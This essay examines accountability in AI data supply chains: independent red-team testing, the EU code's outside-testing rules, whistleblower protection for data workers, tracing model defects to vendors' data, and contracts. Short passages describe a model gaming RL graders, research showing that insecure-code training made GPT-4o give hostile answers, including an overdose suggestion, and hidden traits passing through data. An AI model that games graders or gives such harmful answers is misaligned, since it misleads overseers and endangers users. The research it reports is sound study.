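The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of the plant. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
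- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average remained 45,000.

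Under the old system, back-checks showed that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new system, mostly at the dirtiest ones.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the results held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors across the two. An auditor who misreported pollution for a paying client could therefore report it more truthfully under different terms, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

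The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because all the plants in the new system got the same package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. An auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no back-checks, and one with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers without random assignment. They also found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, though not from a randomised comparison.

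The results carry over only partly to AI testing. Pollution can be measured again a few days later, but if a second red team finds a flaw that the first missed, the first team may have been careless or just unlucky. An outside body could instead give testers a model with a planted weakness and see who reports it. It could also rerun attacks from a tester's records to confirm the results.

Random assignment would be harder too. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked on plants in the study, but far fewer organisations can test whether an advanced model would help someone build a biological weapon. Labs also have good security reasons to limit who sees an unreleased model. An independent body could still choose from a short list of approved testers and pay them from a fund to which all labs contributed. That would remove a tester's main reason to please a particular lab, even when a test has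 no single right answer.

The drop in pollution probably also depended on the regulator's power to fine or close plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports exposed the worst polluters to severe punishment. A lab would not face the same pressure from an honest red-team report that only it sees.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's rules for outside testing address access and scope better than who chooses the tester. They are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. Signing the code is voluntary and gives labs one way to comply with some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its chairs assumed, in a statement published with it, that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the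 duties it covers.

A lab that signs must normally have independent external evaluators test its model for serious large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, in addition to running its own tests. "Independent external" means that the evaluator doesn't depend on the lab financially, operationally or through its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the lab's control. The definition doesn't say how much income from a lab makes a firm financially dependent. A data vendor that relied on one lab as heavily as Appen once relied on Google should probably not count as independent. It is less clear whether one paid assignment would disqualify a red-team firm.

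If any payment from the lab counted as dependence, someone else would have to pay the lab's testers. The code doesn't set up a fund for this, and it leaves the lab to appoint the evaluator, so it lacks the two changes that most directly separated auditors from their clients in Gujarat.

The code is stronger on what testers get. They should have suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant information about the training data, enough computing power and enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and testing methods. The lab must not store or analyse a tester's questions and the model's answers without permission, because it could then fix the answers to those exact questions without fixing the underlying weakness.

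One of two exceptions lets a lab skip outside testing for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose safety it has already established or that was on the market before the chapter appeared. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the lab must have no reason to foresee a materially different danger. Labs therefore have a reason to welcome low scores, and a benchmark with faults like those in SWE-bench Verified could let a lab skip outside testing for a more dangerous model.

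The other exception applies when a lab looks early for a qualified evaluator but can't appoint one. The code's example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 business days. A lab that uses this exception must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. A lab that offered unattractive terms might find nobody, so a regulator should check the terms as well as whether the lab searched.

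Measure 3.5 of the code gives some protection to people who test models after release. Labs that sign the code agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them for testing or for publishing what they find. Evaluators must follow the lab's disclosure procedure and meet other conditions, such as not deliberately endangering the public or misusing private data. The lab can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. Because this promise is in the measure on monitoring after release, a firm hired before release should ask for the same terms in its contract.

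### Protection for testers without a contract

Many people who find flaws in models have no agreement with the lab. Testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice can violate its terms of use, so an honest researcher may look like an abuser and lose access. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that labs promise not to take legal action against researchers, or close their accounts, for good-faith safety research that follows agreed disclosure rules.

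The proposal would protect only research that follows the rules, because a criminal could falsely claim to be doing research. Under the proposal, universities or other outsiders could help decide who gets protected access. A lab could still investigate suspicious use, but it would not be the only judge of whether a critic was acting in good faith.

Voluntary promises are weaker than legislation because a lab can refuse to make them. American researchers also sought an exemption from a copyright rule against bypassing technical locks. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than the rule. With the exemption, a lab could still have closed a researcher's account.

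### Why a worker might stay silent

A worker on the overdose batch who notices an outdated dose in the grading guide usually has even less reason to speak up than a red-team firm. Reporting the mistake takes time she may not be paid for, and the lab and its users get the benefit. Following the guide won't hurt her score, but the vendor may mark her answer as an error if she uses her own judgement instead.

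A worker who finds a problem may also not know which lab to tell. Futurism, drawing on a New York magazine investigation, reports that Mercor doesn't tell workers whose model they are training and that contracts often end abruptly. The worker's only contact may be a team lead at the vendor. If the vendor fears that the lab will blame it for delays or complaints, it may not pass the warning on.

Confidentiality agreements add another risk. Labs have good reasons to use them. For example, publishing instructions for testing a model's safeguards could help someone evade those safeguards, and training data may contain private information. But a worker who has signed a broad agreement may not know whether she can tell a regulator about a danger, and may not be able to afford a lawyer to find out. An agreement could easily name the authorities and lab contacts she may always report to.

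### Sama and Meta's camera glasses

Workers at Sama's Nairobi office labelled footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to train Meta's AI to interpret what the camera recorded. In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published anonymous accounts from these workers, who said they had seen bank details and people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. The footage came from users who had agreed to share data for AI training, according to Fortune (2026), but one worker thought some of the people filmed did not know they were being recorded.

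The workers had no way to flag footage that seemed to have been recorded without consent, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*, and Sama's contracts typically included non-disclosure agreements. "If you start asking questions, you are gone," one worker said, as quoted in NDTV's *Meta Fires Kenyan Company Whose Workers Revealed Ray-Ban AI Glasses Recorded Users*.

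The worker whom Arends calls Grace said a search for the source of the leak began after the exposé. She recalled a warning to staff: "if we find you, we are going to deal with you." Sims reports in *Meta contractor fires 1,100 AI trainers* that other employees described shifts with no work and tighter security while Sama looked for the whistleblowers.

Meta then ended the contract, and on 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people. The Next Web reports that they had six days' notice. Grace had worked for Sama for more than a decade and earned about $230 a month before tax. She said staff were told that Meta had left because of the exposé.

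Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, but did not specify which ones. Sama said that nobody had ever told it of a failure and that it had consistently met Meta's operational, security and quality standards. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against the workers who had spoken out and was really enforcing "standards of secrecy". The Next Web reports that Meta had not responded to this allegation.

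The timing makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it. Meta might have had earlier complaints about Sama, or it might have considered the leak itself a security failure. It could also have wanted to distance itself from a scandal without meaning to punish anyone. Records from before February showing that Sama had missed standards would support Meta's account, but Meta has not made any public.

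Whatever Meta's motive, the outcome discourages reporting. A few people spoke anonymously, and more than a thousand lost their jobs within two months. A worker at another vendor may now worry about her colleagues' jobs as well as her own, and those colleagues have a reason to stop her from talking.

The exposé did get the attention of people with power over Meta. According to The Next Web, Britain's data protection regulator asked the company for information, Kenya's opened an investigation, and a US law firm filed a class action on behalf of consumers. These responses concern privacy, and the workers had not reported a defect that made a model dangerous. But someone who found such a defect on the same project would have had the same employer, a similar confidentiality agreement and no safe internal channel for reporting it.

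Since the workers used Meta's software, Meta could have added a button for reporting problems directly to it. This would have let workers bypass Sama's managers, though they would still have needed protection from both companies.

A reporting system that exists only inside a vendor can disappear when the vendor closes. In November 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was liquidating its assets, according to a letter to its creditors.

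### Who does whistleblower law protect?

Legal protection depends on who makes the report as well as what it contains. A vendor's worker would have very different protection under the EU Whistleblower Directive, California's SB 53 and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Law or bill | People it covers | Does it cover a vendor's worker? | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
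| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019) | Employees, self-employed people and anyone working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers, among others | Yes | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including privacy and product safety, and breaches of the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | A frontier developer's employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Generally no | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, and violations of the state's frontier AI law |
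| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Probably, at least against the firm that pays her | Violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers |

The EU Directive fits outsourced work best. It protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, and a confidentiality agreement can't remove that protection. Workers can report to their employer or directly to an authority. They can go to the press if those reports get no proper response in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or be ineffective. The Sama workers went to journalists, so under the Directive they would have needed to show that one of these conditions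 applied.

The Directive also covers retaliation between companies. It forbids cancelling a contract for goods or services in retaliation, and its protection can extend to the company a whistleblower works for. A lab that dropped a vendor because one of the vendor's workers had made a protected report could therefore be breaking the law. But a court would still have to decide why the lab ended the contract, and a lab can often cite cost or quality as the reason.

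Even when the Directive covers a worker, it may not cover the worker's complaint. For example, an outdated dose in a grading guide is dangerous, but it may not breach any EU law that the Directive covers. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter saw limits in the existing protections and recommended that the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees advanced models, set up its own channel for whistleblowers. The AI Office opened one in November 2025.

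SB 53 is much narrower. Its AI-specific protection would not normally cover a vendor's red-teamer who finds that a model can help with a biological attack, because she is not the lab's employee. It might cover her if a court treated the lab as her joint employer. Many of the lab's own staff don't qualify either, because their jobs don't involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An early draft of the bill also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, but legislators removed those groups.

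The subject matter is also narrow. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Bad advice about overdoses could hurt many people one at a time without meeting this definition. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but a dangerous answer isn't necessarily illegal.

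The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be more useful to data workers because it includes independent contractors. It would also cover reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody had broken a law. If a vendor ignored a freelancer's warning about the overdose guide, the freelancer would have a better case under this bill than under SB 53. But the bill forbids retaliation by employers, so it would apply more clearly to the vendor than to a lab that ended the vendor's whole contract.

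None of these measures would be easy for a worker in Nairobi to use. Even if a law's wording covered her, she would need a court with jurisdiction over the company that retaliated against her, and enough money or outside help to bring a case there.

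## Does responsibility for a defect get lost between firms?

Suppose nobody reports the outdated dose in the overdose guide, and after release the chatbot tells some users that a dangerous amount is safe. The lab bought training data from five vendors. To hold one of them to account, the lab has to trace the chatbot's answers back to the data behind them.

### Training the model again without one batch

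The most direct way to find the cause is an ablation, which means repeating the training without one vendor's batch to see whether the chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers. If the original chatbot answers 2% of test questions dangerously and the retrained one only 0.4%, the omitted batch probably caused most of the problem.

Ablations are expensive, partly because training involves chance. Two models that learn from the same data in a different order won't behave identically, so the lab has to train several copies of each version. Labs use much of the data they buy from vendors in the later training stage. If one run of that stage costs $200,000 (an invented figure), three runs with all the data and three more leaving out each of the five vendors in turn would make 18 runs and cost $3.6 million. The lab also has to test each version on many questions. If removing a batch lowers the rate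 of dangerous answers only from 2% to 1.6%, each version must answer about 9,000 questions before the gap is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

A lab with many vendors can save money by leaving out several batches at once. With 16 vendors, it could train without the batches from eight of them. If the dangerous answers disappear, the source is among those eight, and the lab can split them in half and repeat the test. This finds the faulty batch in four rounds instead of 16, but only if a single batch is faulty.

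Training a smaller model would be cheaper, but it may not reveal the same fault, because a small model might never find the flaw in an RL environment that taught the large one to cheat. In Rajan's tests of programming tasks, a newer model fooled more than twice as many graders as an older one.

Removing a batch also removes whatever was good in it. If the vendor that supplied the outdated dose also supplied most of the careful warnings, the chatbot could get worse without that vendor's data, and the vendor would look valuable despite the error. The lab would learn more by correcting the suspect items and retraining, but it would first have to know which items to suspect.

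### Estimating each item's influence

Influence methods try to predict the result of an ablation without the extra training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, and each training item shifts them in some direction. If moving in that direction makes the dangerous answer more likely, the method assigns the item some of the blame.

For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, and moving them in the direction (3, 1) makes the dangerous answer more likely. Item A moves them by (2, 0) and item B by (−1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 6 for A (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) and −1 for B (3 × −1 + 1 × 2), so A made the dangerous answer more likely and B made it slightly less likely.

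The usual formula for an item's score is qᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the item's push on the model's parameters, q is the direction that makes the dangerous answer more likely, and H measures how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in each direction. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so with a billion parameters it would have a billion billion entries, and researchers have to approximate it. To judge a vendor, the lab would add up the scores of all the vendor's items.

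These methods now work on fairly large models. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) searched a training text of more than 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for the passages that most influenced an eight-billion-parameter model. Their method was the best at finding passages that affected the model's answers, but a keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. For the overdose answers, a keyword search might therefore lead a lab to the vendor whose data contained the wrong dose, while influence scores might lead it to another vendor whose data taught the chatbot to name doses confidently.

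The estimates from existing methods also often match the real effect of removing data only weakly, as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) note in *MAGIC*. Their own method came close to the real effect in experiments on models much smaller than a commercial chatbot, but it has to work backwards through the whole training run for each behaviour the lab wants to explain. It also needs the training data and an exact record of how training went, which only the lab has, so a vendor that the lab blamed on this basis could not check the calculation.

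Outsiders can search the training data of some models whose makers publish it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, that finds wording in a model's answer that also appears verbatim in its training text. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds. A match shows where the wording occurs, but the model may have learned the answer from somewhere else.

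A model's bad behaviour can also come from data on an unrelated subject. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It sometimes suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. A lab investigating that answer would naturally start with its medical data and the vendor that labelled it, even though the cause was a coding dataset.

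In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that reading the dataset that caused a defect may not reveal the cause. They had a model with a particular trait, such as a fondness for owls, write lists of numbers. When a second model built on the same base model was trained on the lists, it picked up the trait, although the lists never mentioned owls. If a vendor's workers secretly used a chatbot built on the lab's own base model to write answers, the chatbot's bad habits might pass to the lab's new model even though the answers looked fine to every reviewer.

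### When two datasets cause a failure together

Adding up influence scores assumes that each item's effect doesn't depend on the others. Suppose vendor A's data teaches the chatbot to give nurses exact maximum doses, which nurses need. Vendor B's data teaches it to believe what people say about themselves, because users disliked proving who they were. With only A's data, the chatbot asks for proof before it gives a dose, and with only B's, it gives nobody a maximum dose. With both, it gives one to anyone who claims to be a nurse.

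The table compares this with a case in which both vendors copy the same outdated dose and either batch alone is enough for the model to learn it. The figures are the share of test questions that get a dangerous answer.

| Data used in training | Harmful only in combination | Either batch is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither batch | 1% | 1% |
| A only | 1% | 21% |
| B only | 1% | 21% |
| Both | 21% | 21% |

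In the first case, removing either batch lowers the rate by 20 percentage points. Judged by ablation, each vendor is therefore responsible for the entire increase, and their shares total 40 points although the increase was only 20. In the second case, removing either batch changes nothing, so by the same test neither vendor is responsible, although both supplied the error.

Economists use the Shapley value to divide a joint result. It averages how much each batch adds across every order in which the batches could arrive. In the first case, A adds nothing if it comes first and 20 points if it comes second, so its share is 10. In the second, it adds 20 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is again 10. The shares now add up correctly, but they are identical in two situations that call for different responses. In the first case, each vendor did reasonable work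 and only the lab saw both datasets, while in the second, both vendors made a mistake.

An exact calculation requires a model for every possible combination of batches, which means 32 models for five vendors and more than a million for 20. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025) describes a way to estimate the values while the model trains, with little extra computation. But it adds up effects within single training steps, so it may miss a combination that does harm only after many steps.

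The coding experiment shows that context can matter this much in a real model. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the model did not become broadly harmful, even though the code was just as insecure. A vendor that supplied only the code could not have known whether it would make the model broadly harmful.

### Keeping records of where data came from

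A provenance record avoids much of the difficult mathematics. For each item, it lists the vendor and any subcontractor, a code for the worker, the version of the guide the worker used, who checked or changed the item, and whether a chatbot helped write it. The lab then adds the filters the item passed and the training runs that used it.

Suppose the lab searches its data for the outdated dose and finds 60 items. Workers labelled 57 of them under version 7 of the guide, although they used that version for only a tenth of the dataset. Those 57 items came from all three vendors working at the time. The record suggests that the error came from the guide, which the lab wrote. Without the record, the lab might have blamed whichever vendor had supplied the most bad items.

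Storing the records costs little, since two kilobytes of notes on each of a million items take up about 2 gigabytes. Getting every firm to fill in the record and then checking that it is true costs more. A vendor may want to hide a cheap subcontractor, and a worker who pasted the questions into a chatbot won't report it. Detailed logs also threaten workers' privacy, though replacing names with codes that only the vendor can match to them reduces the problem.

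A record of where each training item came from can't show how the item affected the model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that different inputs can lead a model to the same output, so nobody can reliably trace an output to a single source. The record also becomes less useful when one model's output is used to train another. If the lab uses last year's chatbot to write this year's training examples, the record will list the chatbot but not the vendor whose bad labels shaped it.

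Records can also disappear when the firm that keeps them closes. Perrigo reported that Sama, for example, is winding down. A lab that might have to investigate a defect two years later needs its own copy of the records.

### How far each firm can see

A lab can demand records only from firms it knows about. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company knows about its supply chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly and may know whom those firms deal with, but it often doesn't know who is involved beyond that. In the overdose example, the lab knows the vendor and perhaps its subcontractor, but probably not the broker that found the worker. The worker may not know which lab she is working for.

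The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how much of their supply chains companies can see. It also deals mainly with companies that build products on AI services, such as a firm that uses Amazon's facial recognition. Those customers usually can't inspect the model they depend on. A lab is in a stronger position with its data vendors because it can refuse to buy from one that won't name its subcontractors.

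How much a lab sees of its vendors' work is partly its own choice. Meta's software, for example, tracked the activity of workers at its contractor Sama. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers arrange their supply chains to keep control while minimising their legal accountability, including by outsourcing labelling to countries with weaker protections. They suggest tracking data flows between companies and requiring companies to disclose their arrangements, but doubt that these measures will easily solve the problem.

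People who work on AI can recognize a potential harm without feeling responsible for addressing it. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, including four university researchers, seven contributors to open-source projects and employees of eight companies. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always thought that dealing with it was somebody else's job.

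One engineer had combined existing components into a machine translation demo. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because others had built it, and he expected whoever used his work next to know about bias. He said the final responsibility lay with the client that deployed the service. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and can't stop a buyer from using it to make gun barrels. A third had no time at work for such questions because nobody above him had asked him to consider them.

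Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand the inside of every part. This is a sensible way to build large systems, but a worker who has learned to ignore the inside of other people's components may also ignore how those components interact. The two datasets about nurses could easily go through this process without anyone asking what their combined effect would be.

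The interviews also included cases where people did act. A team that had doubts about software for tracking garment workers kept delaying the project until the client went away. One company cancelled a contract after a customer used its software in a way that drew bad publicity. Participants cared more about harm when they knew the users, worried about their reputation or had to explain their job to friends.

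This is good evidence of how some engineers think, but not of how common the attitude is. The researchers recruited participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and recommendations. All but one of the participants were men, and the interviews predate ChatGPT. According to Widder's own summary, *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (2023), the participants ranged from data labellers to people who built finished products, but the published examples come mostly from engineers. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of safety staff at today's labs and their data vendors.

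### What happens to the person who was harmed

Hopkins and colleagues classified the participants in AI supply chains by role, using public information about companies and their products, and then asked what each could do about a failure. They distinguish between stopping the harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it from happening again. They warn that a chain can create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every company can plausibly blame another.

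In the main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital uses one company's program to turn doctors' speech into text and another company's model to identify patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An electronic records system connects the two. The speech company releases an update that works better overall but mistranscribes a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The sepsis model then receives worse information and misses some high-risk patients. Several hospitals drop the sepsis company, which has changed nothing and may not know that the speech program exists.

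Replacing the sepsis model wouldn't help if the new one received the same faulty notes. The speech company could fix the problem, but it may not know it caused one, and it has little reason to look for evidence that it owes someone money. Data vendors can face much the same problem. If the lab trained its reward model on vendor A's labels and then used it to score answers in vendor B's environment, a mistake in A's labels could look like a defect in B's environment.

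Hopkins and colleagues also ask whether it would be better for one company to own the whole chain. Such a company could test an update against everything that depends on it, and would know where each part came from. But outsiders would find it harder to see what had gone wrong, and the company would have little reason to admit fault. By this argument, a lab that brought all its labelling in-house would get better at finding its own mistakes but might not become easier for others to hold to account.

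Even if a lab moved the work in-house, it might still be unclear who was responsible for a defect. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the causes of AI unaccountability into nine categories and separates gaps between organisations from gaps within them. When several teams or levels of management share a task, accountability can become so diluted that nobody has to answer for the result. The team that wrote the overdose guide could blame the team that chose the filter, just as two vendors could blame each other.

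The hiring industry offers a real-world comparison. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed research from three academic databases and analysed three laws on automated hiring. They conclude that bias can emerge from how components interact. A program that reads CVs may look fair by itself but contribute to discrimination when another program ranks the results and the employer sets a cut-off.

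Suppose one vendor's CV reader leaves dates blank if they are in a foreign format. A second vendor's ranking program treats a blank as no experience, and the employer rejects anyone with less than two years, so a qualified applicant gets rejected because of a date format. The first vendor can say that its program never guesses, the second that its program ranks the data it receives, and the employer that two years is a reasonable requirement.

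Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that no single participant can see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates. That seems too strong for AI data work. An employer buys finished software whose vendor can keep its methods secret, but a lab chooses the data, runs the training and can test the resulting model. The lab may fail to explain a defect, as the work on data attribution shows, but it can see more of the system than any other participant. Their study also didn't measure how often bias arises from interactions, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

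### The Mercor breach

The 2026 breach at Mercor shows what several companies did after a failure that more than one of them might have prevented. Because it was a security failure, it can't establish whether companies could trace a dangerous answer to its source.

The attack began two steps away from Mercor. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and through it obtained the login details of a maintainer of LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The group used the login to publish two versions of the library containing code that stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say in *Security Townhall Updates* that this happened at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and that the versions stayed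 online for about 40 minutes. The Next Web gives the date as 27 March, but the founders' account is closer to the event.

Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack, Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. According to court filings and the hackers' claims, the hackers stole about four terabytes of data, including source code, a user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The stolen data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

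It is much less clear what the labs lost. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all been Mercor clients, and the breach may have revealed how they selected data, instructed labellers and trained their models. No public account confirms which lab's material the hackers took. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. Google was reportedly assessing the damage.

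Two people filed class actions against Mercor on 1 April, and one complaint, *Deboni v. Mercor.io Corporation*, names only Mercor, not LiteLLM, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The other argues that Mercor relied on the LiteLLM library without monitoring it well enough. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The suits also included complaints about how Mercor monitored its contractors and shared data with clients. Mercor strongly disputed the claims.

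Within days, investigators traced the technical cause from Mercor to LiteLLM to Trivy. Software defects are easier to trace than defects in training data because each software release has a version number and a time of publication. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also listed checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, for the versions it had verified, so any customer could check its own copy against the list. A lab could calculate a checksum for a vendor's dataset too, but this would show only that nobody had altered the file since delivery, and would not detect an error that was already there, such as a wrong dose.

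Identifying LiteLLM as the source of the defect did not prevent it from failing again. After the March attack, the company introduced a new release process with stronger security checks. In October, attackers used a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May to help distribute another malicious version, which customers downloaded about 49,000 times. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that LiteLLM had noticed the mistake and removed the file but never cancelled the key.

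Mercor, meanwhile, kept growing. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was telling investors it could raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of the previous October. The talks were at an early stage, and the lawsuits could still prove expensive.

### Does the public know whom to blame?

Products like ChatGPT and Gemini are publicly tied to the labs that make them. The lab chose the vendors, wrote the guidelines, mixed the data and decided that the model was ready. A user who gets a dangerous answer can complain to the lab without knowing who labelled which item, and the lab can drop a vendor it distrusts without proving anything in court.

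Courts and journalists also usually start with the AI developer. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in 2025, not a firm that had supplied training data. The reports about Meta's camera glasses put pressure on Meta as well as Sama, although Sama employed the people who watched the footage. The headline of Perrigo's article about Sama's liquidation identifies Sama by its former clients, Meta and OpenAI.

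Labs sometimes use the chain of vendors to distance themselves from a complaint. After the Guardian's 2025 investigation of people who rated answers from Gemini, Google said that its suppliers employ the raters and assign them temporarily to give feedback on its products. That may accurately describe who employs the raters, but it doesn't explain who set the time limits or who should answer for a bad rating. Google also claimed that ratings don't directly affect its models, which further distanced the product from the raters' work.

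Widder compares OpenAI's response to complaints about its outsourced data labellers with Nike's early response to complaints about sweatshops. Both companies pointed to their subcontractors. Critics kept naming Nike, which later began to inspect its suppliers and, in 2005, published a list of the factories it used. This gives some reason to think that a famous brand can't blame its suppliers forever. But Nike took years to change, and photographs of a factory are easier to understand than a mislabelled preference dataset.

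People usually go to the lab first, but the plaintiffs in the Mercor lawsuits sued Mercor because they had given it their documents and interviews. People tend to pursue the company they dealt with, which is the lab when the complaint is about a chatbot's answer and the vendor when a contractor's passport is stolen.

Academic work on regulation offers some support for holding one company primarily responsible. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines four regulatory systems, including data protection and British financial services. It finds that risks can arise when several suppliers' technologies interact, and that putting the whole burden on one company makes little sense. Reed and colleagues would still keep the regulated company primarily responsible, but would add duties for suppliers based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could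 have prevented. In their main examples, the regulated company is a business that uses AI, such as a bank, and knows less about the model than its developer does. The case for holding a lab primarily responsible is stronger, because the lab controls more. Cobbe and colleagues also accept that it is sometimes right to hold a single organisation to account.

So responsibility can be clear to the public but unclear to the firms in the chain. The overdose chatbot's users know that the lab must answer for the error, but the lab may never learn whether it came from the lab's own guide, from one vendor, or from two datasets that were harmful only in combination. In the Mercor breach, by contrast, the companies knew how the attackers had got in, but a contractor whose passport was stolen had good reason to sue only the company she had heard of. Legal rules on proof and shared liability determine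 how far an injured person can make the companies bear either kind of uncertainty.

Making the lab answer to the public doesn't automatically make vendors careful. If a court made the lab pay for every defect, the vendor in the earlier example would still skip the $20,000 pharmacist's review, because its chance of being caught would stay the same. But the lab would then have reason to pay for the review, since it prevents $80,000 of expected harm, and to ask for a record that the pharmacist had read the answers. Checking that record is much easier than finding which of a million items led the chatbot to give the wrong dose.

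## What can contracts do?

A lab that wants a pharmacist to read the overdose answers can require this in the vendor's contract. The contract can also let the lab inspect the pharmacist's records, hold back part of the fee, or make the vendor pay for harm. In the earlier example, skipping the $20,000 review raised the chance of a serious defect from 2% to 10% but cost the vendor only $4,000 on average, because the lab traced just one defect in ten. To change the vendor's decision, the contract has to raise that average cost above $20,000.

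### Defining and testing the work

A contract's specification describes what the vendor must deliver. The vendor can save money on anything the specification leaves out. A specification can require a result, such as 98% accuracy, or a way of working, such as having a pharmacist read every answer that names a dose. A vendor can meet an overall accuracy target while getting every rare, dangerous question wrong, so a rule about how to work is often better for safety data. However, the vendor may follow such a rule mechanically, for example by having the pharmacist skim the answers.

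A specification also passes on the lab's mistakes. If the grading guide contains an outdated dose, a vendor that follows it has still met the contract. The lab can reduce this problem by requiring the vendor to report doubts about the guide and promising not to penalise it for doing so.

A contract can also include an acceptance test, a fixed period in which the lab can check a delivery and reject it. This gives the vendor a reason to be careful, because the lab can find defects before it mixes the batch with other data. Suppose the test catches half of all serious defects, the lab drops the vendor when it finds one, and the lab traces a tenth of the defects that the test misses. Skipping the pharmacist's review would then cost the vendor $22,000 on average, so the review is just worth paying for. If the test caught only 40%, the average cost of skipping would be $18,400, and the vendor would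 skip the review.

Acceptance tests fail when a vendor learns what the lab checks and is careful only about that. They also fail when the lab is in a hurry. A contract may treat a delivery as accepted if the lab hasn't objected by a deadline, and a lab about to start an expensive training run may let the deadline pass.

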